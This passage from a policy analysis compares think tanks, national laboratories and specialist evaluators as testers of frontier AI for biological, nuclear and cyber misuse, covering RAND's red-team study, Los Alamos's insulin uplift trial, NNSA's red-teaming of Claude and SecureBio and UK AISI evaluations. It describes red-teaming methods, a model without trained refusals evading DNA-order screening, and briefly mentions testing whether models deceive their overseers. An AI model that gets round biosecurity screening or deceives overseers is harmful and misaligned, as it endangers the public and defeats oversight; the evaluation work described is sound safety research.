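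The acknowledgments in the red-team report make it possible to follow one study through these steps. RAND published the research design as a separate paper in 2023, and a quality assurance manager, Jim Powers, gave that paper its own management review. For the results, Mouton and colleagues thank four people who reviewed the text:

| Reviewer | Position at the time | Tie to RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Li Ang Zhang | Codirector of RAND's Center for Scalable Computing and Analysis | Staff |
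| Osonde Osoba | Senior AI researcher at a large social media platform | Adjunct |
| Bruce Hoffman | Professor at Georgetown University | Adjunct |
| James Michael Gilmore | Former head of operational testing at the Department of Defense, adjunct with the Institute for Defense Analyses | None stated |

Caitlin Lee, who directed the acquisition and technology program, then oversaw quality assurance with two associate directors. Paul DeLuca, the acting associate director of the National Security Research Division, did the final management review. Robin Meili coordinated that stage for the Global and Emerging Risks division, whose vice president, Jim Mitre, sent comments. The report ends with RAND's conflict-of-interest policy and a statement of who funded it.

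This is a lot of checking for a report of about two dozen pages. RTI Press, the publishing arm of another research institute, asks for at least two formal reviews, from inside and outside the institute, according to its *Information and Instructions for Reviewers*. Smaller think tanks often do less checking. On Think Tanks, a website about policy institutes, described ten in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Nine had a review process, but only four had written it down.

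RAND tells donors on its fundraising site that experts "inside and outside of RAND" review its work. Gilmore, a former head of weapons testing, clearly counts as outside and was a good choice to examine an experiment. Osoba and Hoffman are harder to classify. An adjunct earns a living elsewhere and can be blunt, but he also has a continuing relationship with the institution whose work he is judging. The White House's Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to consider such relationships, including reviewers' independence from the agency, when they choose reviewers. That rule does not bind RAND on a gift-funded study, but by its standard the 2024 report had one fully independent reviewer out of four.

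The review process also let through a wrong percentage for biological attacks, a doubtful estimate of the sample size needed, and a failure to report whether the graders were blinded. Mouton and colleagues name their reviewers but do not publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer raised these points. None of these problems overturns the main finding, but they suggest that several layers of management review cannot replace review by a skeptical statistician.

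Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always reduce bias. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) summarizes studies in which disclosure reduced bias among medical advisers, whose professional norm is to put the patient first, but increased it in a financial setting where people expected self-interest. If the same holds for policy research, how well RAND's disclosure policy works depends on the professional culture there.

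### RAND CAST and Canary

The center behind the red-team study no longer exists under that name. According to RAND, CAST builds on the work of the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Wei put at 70 to 100 people in 2025, and the Meselson Center, which built cybersecurity tests. Besides evaluation, CAST researchers study the electricity and computing power that AI needs, the security of AI companies, pandemic preparedness, and the risk of "mirror life," a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

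CAST's director, Sella Nevo, came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning to forecast floods. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) he called CAST "pretty uniquely placed," because it understands the technology and also has credibility with the national security community. Much of that credibility arrived with people who had worked in government:

- Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and later led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House.
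- Alstott managed research programs at IARPA and then held posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office.
- Guerra worked at the White House science office and then at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks.

Guerra said in an interview with RAND that she took part in federal red-team experiments before joining the organization, so she knows what government testers look for and what they struggle with. But policymakers who want RAND to provide a second opinion on the government's tests should know that Guerra, who now leads RAND's work on biology, helped build the government's testing program.

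Canary, an initiative that CAST runs with METR, began with a grant of about $38 million from The Audacious Project in 2024, a little under half of it for METR. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR measures how well AI systems act as autonomous agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, while RAND mainly assesses misuse. RAND's *Canary* describes RAND as contributing experience in policy research and METR technical skill. Matheny said Canary was RAND's first project to assess frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, while they were still in development.

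The division made sense in 2024, when a typical misuse test had a person use a chatbot, but it has since blurred. Nevo said that current models can work with remotely operated "cloud" laboratories from start to finish with no human involved, and that adding agents to RAND's evaluations had revealed capabilities that earlier tests missed. A misuse evaluation now needs METR's kind of expertise as much as RAND's, which is a better argument for the partnership than the one its founders gave.

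The Audacious Project's goal for 2027 is that any new AI system can undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release. One partnership could not test every new model itself, so the goal is more plausible if Canary develops methods that others can use. METR says it will help companies, governments and research partners run tests. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that added its own gift in September 2025, also wanted Canary to develop evaluation methods, test systems and share the findings, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

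### Most think tanks advise

Few other think tanks do anything like this. Most of those that work on AI misuse write about how others should test:

- CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, recommended that AI labs evaluate their models before training and before deployment.
- IAPS (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advised NIST to define the different kinds of red-teaming.
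- The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) introduces fellows who will draft policy proposals, including one on independent assessment of frontier models.
- The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for public investment in model evaluation and safeguards.

The case for think tanks as testers is mostly a case for RAND, largely because realistic tests are expensive, and it would extend only to institutes with similar resources. Wei described RAND's methods as a ladder of increasing realism and expense, from multiple-choice questions through open-ended questions and long multi-step tasks to trials with human participants. The red-team study needed dozens of mock attackers, a panel of graders and a secure network, far more than writing policy advice requires. RAND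 has about 2,000 employees to draw on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown University, is small by comparison, though he told Schneider that it can use the university's infrastructure.

Advice without experiments can still be valuable, and RAND does that kind of work too. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of models that anyone can download. Only one family met all four of the standards they applied, and most met none. No single experiment could have revealed that gap in testing. When RAND recommends more independent testing, it is also recommending its own services, an awkward interest that an institute that only advises does not have.

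Closeness to policymakers also carries a political risk. Matheny played it down in the interview with Schneider, saying that RAND receives occasional angry letters and that pressure was no worse than in earlier decades. He credited the career civil servants who pose most of RAND's questions and stay in their jobs when administrations change. That protection covers sponsored research, but CAST chooses many of its own questions and funds that work with gifts. When a politician objects to one of its findings about AI, there may be no civil servant who asked for the research.

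## The case for federally funded centers and national laboratories

A politician who dislikes one of CAST's findings can object that nobody in government asked for it. That objection is harder to make about a federally funded center (FFRDC), because its sponsoring agency either assigned the work or approved the budget for it. Sponsors also tend to keep their centers for decades. Los Alamos dates from the Second World War, and the CERT Division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has studied computer break-ins since 1988. A center that lasts this long can repeat an experiment on successive models and still employ the people who remember what went wrong the last time.

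The case for federally funded centers and national laboratories depends on their staff with security clearances, secret knowledge of real weapons programs, and working laboratories, which a think tank can't easily acquire. Their tenure would matter little without these advantages. How much the advantages matter depends on the weapon.

### Secrets, skills and equipment

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is dangerous, a tester has to know the right answer, which is secret. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, so a company could not lawfully keep an accurate answer key on its ordinary servers even if its own staff had worked out the answers. A tester without clearance can compare the model's output with published physics, but would miss a model that had pieced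 together something no textbook contains. Anthropic gave a similar reason for bringing in the government, saying the information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone.

Secrets matter less in biology because much of the relevant science is public, and RAND's red-team study deliberately used nothing classified. Hands-on skill is scarcer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. They add that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but the raw materials of biology are abundant in nature. Testing skill requires lab benches, instruments, safety staff and a board that approves research on human subjects. Los Alamos, where the researchers work, already had all of these.

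The centers' advantage is smallest in testing for cyberattacks. Security firms employ many people who break into networks for a living, and much of what they know is public. A center can add knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate, some of it secret, and simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone, though private firms build such networks too.

### Insulin at Los Alamos

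OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their partnership on July 10, 2024. OpenAI (2024) planned to have experts and novices use GPT-4o, including its then-unreleased voice features, for standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. A novice could point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) tied the project to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave the Energy Department's laboratories a part in evaluating frontier models, and the study continued after the order was revoked.

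The study also shrank before Romero-Severson and colleagues published it in December 2025. The published version had no expert participants and left out voice and video. Volunteers in early runs had found voice and video distracting, and they kept getting instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers switched to o1, an OpenAI model that participants queried by typing.

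The researchers randomly assigned ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to two groups of five, one with the internet alone and the other with the internet plus o1. Over three days, each person had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin), and prepare a sample for a mass spectrometer, an instrument that can identify proteins. Anyone who failed could try once more.

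| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Mass spectrometer found the protein | 2 | 3 |

The gap on the first attempt, though it looks large, could be due to chance. With groups this small, a gap of two or more people in either direction would occur about half the time even if the model were useless. Only a gap of four or five people would have been statistically significant. The researchers said the study was too small to establish significance and called the results "consistent with" uplift. The experts on hand also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed any difference between the groups.

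The table does contain one good argument for testing in a real laboratory. Seven people completed all three days, but mass spectrometry found the protein in only five of their samples. A study that relied on bacterial growth would have counted two failures as successes, one in each group. RAND's graders, who scored written plans, had no comparable way to check whether a plan that looked sound would have worked.

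Romero-Severson and colleagues drew the more radical lesson that uplift studies should abandon formal hypothesis testing, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and should record in detail where and how participants go wrong. They base the number of participants on how persistent an attacker would be. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they would start with about 100 people using the model. Their reasoning seems to be that such an attacker would try about 100 times on average, so a study of that size might catch a success that happens once in 100 tries. It would still miss such a success about 37% of the time.

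Detailed observation is clearly useful for finding things like the red-button problem, but giving up on measurement goes too far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Its investigators were blinded and registered their statistical plan before they learned who had used a model. They call it the largest public trial of its kind and describe earlier hands-on studies, including Los Alamos's, as rare, very small or short. A controlled laboratory trial is therefore possible if somebody pays for enough participants.

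The Los Alamos team also found that its own task was too easy. Three of the five people without a model finished it. A good test of uplift should be so hard that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since otherwise the model has little room to help. The researchers suggested limiting the time or supplying incomplete reagents. They also recommended splitting a procedure into independent parts, so that someone who fails at the start can still attempt the rest.

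A study like theirs takes weeks to months, so nobody can run one for every new model. Their most practical proposal is for a consortium to run one or a few large trials, find out exactly where a model helps people, and turn those points into a benchmark that can be run automatically on later models. This would suit the national laboratories well, since they are among the few organizations that can run such expensive trials, and many others could then run the benchmark.

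Los Alamos paid for the study out of its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which funds research that a national laboratory chooses for itself. OpenAI supplied access to the models and some technical help. The full paper was published with a line for every participant, which is more than the other partnerships in this section produced. Both institutions also publicized the work before the paper came out, and both made claims that a study of ten people making insulin cannot support. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) called it a successful effort to assess the risk that advanced models pose "in creating bioweapons". That July, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) announced that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills.

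### Nuclear questions

A contractor runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

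Neither side has published what the red team found. In its account, Anthropic does not disclose whether Claude gave the testers anything useful, how many questions they asked, or how the two models compared. No 2026 results appear to be public either. A tool that came out of the testing did become public in August 2025. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than, say, reactor engineering or nuclear medicine. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

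NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked that the classifier's results matched the intended labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right on 96.2% of all prompts.

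Those three percentages are consistent only if a little under three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Small error rates matter because real attempts at misuse are probably very rare. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were a real attempt, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about ten false alarms for every attempt it caught.

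Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic and found false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

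However, the prompts were based on examples that NNSA supplied, and the classifier was based on NNSA's list. A good score therefore shows that Anthropic implemented the agency's guidance faithfully, but it is little evidence that the guidance covers what a real weapons program would ask. Only someone with access to the classified red-teaming could judge that.

Even so, this is the best example so far of what a weapons agency can contribute. It turned secret knowledge into something a company could use, without revealing the knowledge itself. Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, for other developers to copy. No think tank could have written that list with the same authority. But the agency deserves as much credit as its FFRDCs, because NNSA's own staff did the red-teaming. Anthropic credits the unnamed laboratories with helping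 to develop the classifier.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The newsletter's article, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), named the classifier among the joint work that the feud might affect. It is not publicly known whether NNSA still tests Claude.

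This weakens the claim that a federal sponsor brings stability. The sponsor may support Los Alamos for another eighty years, but the government as a whole can cut ties with the company whose model Los Alamos or NNSA is testing, over a dispute unrelated to the tests.

### Cyber skills

The work on cyberattacks required less secret information, and more of that work is public. The Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI wrote a paper that recommends ways to evaluate language models for cybersecurity but reports no results. Evaluators had been giving models the exams that human professionals take. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had done very well on a common exam for penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses. The Software Engineering Institute's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models* explains that such exams aren't enough because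 a model can recall facts without being able to apply them.

According to a summary by OODA Loop, a security news site, the paper also recommends that evaluators decide whether they are measuring capability or risk. The ability to write malicious code, for example, is a capability, and whether it is a risk depends on who would use it, against what, and what they could already do without it. The paper advises against generalizing from tests of one or two models. RAND's red-team study, published at about the same time, tested only two models but drew its main conclusion about language models in general.

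MITRE went on to test models itself. Its engineers began work in the spring of 2024 on OCCULT, a framework for measuring how well models can carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis et al., 2025) includes three trial benchmarks. One is a multiple-choice test of what real attackers know, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was the first to answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. In another, models act as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulated network, where newer versions of Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral did markedly better than older ones.

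The 90% score drew the most attention, but the Software Engineering Institute's paper advises against relying on this kind of result. The simulation is better evidence because a model has to find its way through a network and choose its next step, but MITRE reports only improvement over earlier models and no comparison with human attackers. MITRE measured capability, and how that capability translates into risk remains an open question.

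MITRE named the models it tested, which RAND had not done. One likely reason is that anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Mixtral, so MITRE did not need their developers' cooperation. To test models that companies keep on their own servers, a center has to negotiate access like everyone else.

### TRAINS and Executive Order 14409

These partnerships paired one company with one institution. In November 2024, the federal government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate testing across agencies. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chaired it. Members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods together and run joint red-team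 exercises on subjects from nuclear security to cyberattacks. The taskforce is attractive to an FFRDC because its own sponsor is a member and can assign it the work, which avoids the restrictions on working for an outside company.

TRAINS does not appear to have published any test results of its own, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing its members have done.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate process for cyber risks. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks.

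The departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The departments may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

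They also had to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. Industry representatives had argued that a longer window would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The Los Alamos study came out seventeen months after its announcement, so testing in this window will presumably consist mostly of automated benchmarks.

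The order expressly rules out a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger. It also reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who know this may not see participation as entirely voluntary.

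The order does not mention FFRDCs, national laboratories or the Energy Department. It also does not cover biological or nuclear misuse, where the case for the laboratories is strongest. Biden's 2023 order explicitly assigned a task to the Energy Department's laboratories. The Congressional Research Service noted that the new order leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmarks, and that it provides no new funding.

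The centers have lost the explicit role they had in 2023, and any role they play now will depend on what their sponsors assign. The NSA sponsors an FFRDC, the Center for Communications and Computing, which the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses runs. The Pentagon and Homeland Security also have centers, including some at RAND and MITRE. Any of these agencies could assign benchmarking to a center it already funds without announcing it. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 offers another route to such work, since it includes the energy secretary among the officials who are to work with industry on the security of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks that work could include joint testing.

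### The sponsor as customer

A sponsor that sets the evaluation tasks may also want to use the model being tested. In January 2025, six months after announcing the biology study and almost a year before the paper appeared, OpenAI agreed to install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. OpenAI presented the deal as building on the earlier evaluation work. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was also available across Livermore until the dispute with the Pentagon put that access in doubt.

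NNSA's leadership is openly eager to adopt AI. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the agency's head, Brandon Williams, told an Amazon conference that the government can no longer set the pace and has to keep up with industry. The Genesis Mission is the administration's program for using AI in science. NNSA had just approved its first cloud system for secret nuclear data, built with Amazon, which was also an Anthropic partner.

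The laboratories' tests still have value. A customer has good reasons to want to know what a model will reveal, especially when it plans to use the model around nuclear secrets. OpenAI also did not pay for the Los Alamos study, whereas many commercial evaluators are paid by the companies whose models they test. The direction of any bias is unclear. A sponsor that has bought a model may not welcome evidence that the model is dangerous, but a laboratory that studies threats gains importance when the threat looks large, and the one visible exaggeration in Los Alamos's publicity made the threat look larger. It would be safest to keep the people who test a model separate from those who buy it, but nothing public shows whether the laboratories do this.

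### Results that nobody outside can check

Los Alamos and MITRE both review what their staff want to publish. Los Alamos's announcements about the OpenAI study carry release numbers, and MITRE's OCCULT paper carries a "Public Release Case Number." These numbers mean the texts were cleared for release, but there is no public count of the texts withheld. Outsiders therefore read only a selection, which probably leaves out the most alarming findings, since those are the most likely to be secret.

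The silence about the results of NNSA's red-teaming of Claude has at least three possible explanations. Claude may have revealed nothing of value, it may have revealed something too dangerous to describe, or the testers may not have pressed hard enough to find out. Anthropic's decision to build a classifier doesn't show which is right, because a careful company might build one in any of these cases. Officials with clearances can ask which explanation is right, but voters, foreign governments and rival developers cannot.

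Secrecy is sometimes the right choice, because a full report of which nuclear questions a model answered correctly would be a guide for anyone who wanted the answers. But secrecy also lowers the quality of research as well as trust in it. Readers could recalculate the sample size in RAND's study because RAND published its scores. Anyone who compares the text of the Los Alamos paper with its table can see that the text contradicts itself about how many of the control group finished on the second attempt. Classified reports presumably contain similar errors, but far fewer people can look for them.

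Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's weapons work for decades, and one could repeat the other's AI tests with full access to the classified material. The sponsor could also publish the parts of a test that reveal nothing about weapons, such as the number of testers and hours, the models tested, whether there was a control group, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Anthropic and NNSA published figures for their classifier without revealing secrets, and they could have done the same for the year of red-teaming before it.

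## The case for specialist evaluators and government testing institutes

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, publishes the kind of detail that Anthropic and NNSA withheld. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives the test dates, model versions and scores, and says that three of its biologists questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours. SecureBio's AI team does this for one model after another, as do METR, RAND's partner in Canary, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Irregular, a company, tests how well models can hack. Governments also have their own testers, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which chairs the TRAINS taskforce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

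The argument for using specialist evaluators and government testing institutes is mostly practical. RAND designed its red-team study from scratch, recruited 45 mock attackers and published results about models that were already half a year old. A specialist already has tests ready, scores from earlier models for comparison, and staff who know how to get the best performance out of a model.

### Eight days with GPT-5.5

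OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and switched off the filter that normally screens users' biology questions. SecureBio started with four sets of questions that it keeps for this purpose. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, many of them about why an experiment went wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 52%. That sounds poor, but every human expert who has taken the test did worse. (Experts often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison is rough.)

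SecureBio then gave the model software tools and let it work alone. One task was to design DNA fragments that would get past the programs DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. GPT-5.5 refused, wholly or partly, in 23% of attempts. It refused more often in a protein-design exercise, and SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. The staff also found that the model sometimes declined to recommend a tool for a dangerous purpose and then named the right tool as suitable for harmless work, which a count of refusals would not have shown.

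These refusals came from training that OpenAI had left in place. For its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version meant for launch refused the DNA-screening task, while the other version evaded a commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. This was the best result SecureBio had recorded, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A tester with only the launch version would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the underlying ability, which is roughly the position RAND was in with LLM A.

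Specialists can also repeat a test cheaply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on a set of long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated tests can catch changes in a model already on the market. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts that measure whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost 30% more likely to refuse the dangerous questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less likely to.

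However, none of these tests measures uplift. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead that team, write in their review *SecureBio AI* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. Answering it takes a trial with human participants, like those at RAND and Los Alamos, and nobody could run one in eight days.

The eight-day window for GPT-5.5 also contained only six weekdays, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four, even after cutting the scope of its test.

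Early versions can also differ from the product. The April version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on SecureBio's hardest knowledge test, but the later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. Either the model or the test settings changed.

### What a public body can ask for

A government institute can combine a specialist's practice with some of the privileges of an FFRDC. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It said that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and that experts from across government can take part through TRAINS. RAND's donor-funded researchers had no classified environment,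 and SecureBio can request a model without safeguards but can't offer a developer the government's goodwill in return.

The best public example of a government institute's testing is a simulated attack that UK AISI calls The Last Ones. A model starts inside a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

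UK AISI did not say when it had received Mythos Preview, so a later test is a better guide to how quickly the institute works. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download the model by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on July 23. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it once in ten attempts. On 41 separate tasks that involve attacking flaws in the software that runs Chrome's JavaScript, it never managed to run its own code, the most serious outcome. The leading US models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

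The institutes took a week and published four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to make the model impossible to recall. The Los Alamos study had taken seventeen months. The comparison is a little unfair because Los Alamos tested people, but officials deciding how to respond to a new model need some answer within days.

Both institutes acknowledge that The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and includes an attack path that its builders know works. Ten attempts per model is also few. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model finished 6 times, up from 3, and became the first to finish the institute's other simulated network. UK AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. That may well be right, but if the two versions were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap of three or more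 finishes, in either direction, in about a quarter of such comparisons.

### New laws that need auditors

Until 2026 no US law required an AI developer to hire an outside evaluator, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. A new Illinois law places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each of these developers must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

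According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its files, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini.

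These auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, which may not involve testing any models. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every biological test it had promised without judging whether those tests were any good. This work suits an accounting firm that hires some AI specialists at least as well as it suits SecureBio. The law still creates some indirect demand for model testing, because a developer's published safety framework has to address third-party evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

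These criteria don't exclude think tanks. RAND would pass the financial test fairly easily if its AI centers are still as independent of industry money as Wei described them, but it would have to show that it can audit as well as do research. SecureBio's problem is independence. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its tests to several frontier developers and has supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics used in designing several models. If it audited one of those developers, it would have a financial tie beyond the audit fee and might be reviewing its own work.

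An FFRDC almost certainly could not take the job, because FFRDCs may not do outside work that the private sector offers, and the Illinois law creates a private market for this work. RAND could still bid through its parts that are not FFRDCs. CAISI and UK AISI could not take the job either, because they are government offices that companies cannot hire.

California's version is voluntary. The governor approved it on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says the state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme and designate private auditors with demonstrated expertise as "independent verification organizations." An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before final passage, describes one audit that checks whether a model complies with state law and another that assesses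 it against an advanced safety standard. The second could involve real misuse testing, depending on what the standard requires. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation to license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check AI companies' work. A state without its own experts can then rely on private ones and concentrate on deciding who is qualified. A think tank that can show the expertise could apply in California, as could METR or SecureBio, but an FFRDC would face the same federal restriction as in Illinois.

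The weakness of any such scheme is that the developer chooses its auditor. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Letting the state assign auditors would fix this.

The White House has increased demand for outside evaluators without adding any rules. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR. The document leaves the companies free to decide who counts as independent.

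### How separate are these bodies?

Specialist evaluators differ less from think tanks and government institutes than their names suggest, because the field is so small. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. The argument for specialists, however, depends on the three being fundamentally different.

Many of these organizations share funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports Canary and has given SecureBio a multi-year grant. METR and RAND shared a grant from the Audacious Project. Someone who distrusts RAND's findings because of its donors would therefore have the same reason to distrust findings from METR or SecureBio.

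Specialists also have ties to the companies whose models they test. SecureBio has received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body. It says it sometimes asks a developer to cover the cost of an assessment but never accepts money that depends on the outcome. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledged in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares an office building with some of their staff. Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, also helps promote business use of Anthropic's tools. Developers commonly pay the commercial evaluators that test their models.

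One result unfavorable to OpenAI suggests that these ties have not silenced SecureBio. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio reported that the model refused only 66% of its high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. This is a single case, like RAND's publication of a finding in tension with Alstott's testimony, and it deserves the same weight.

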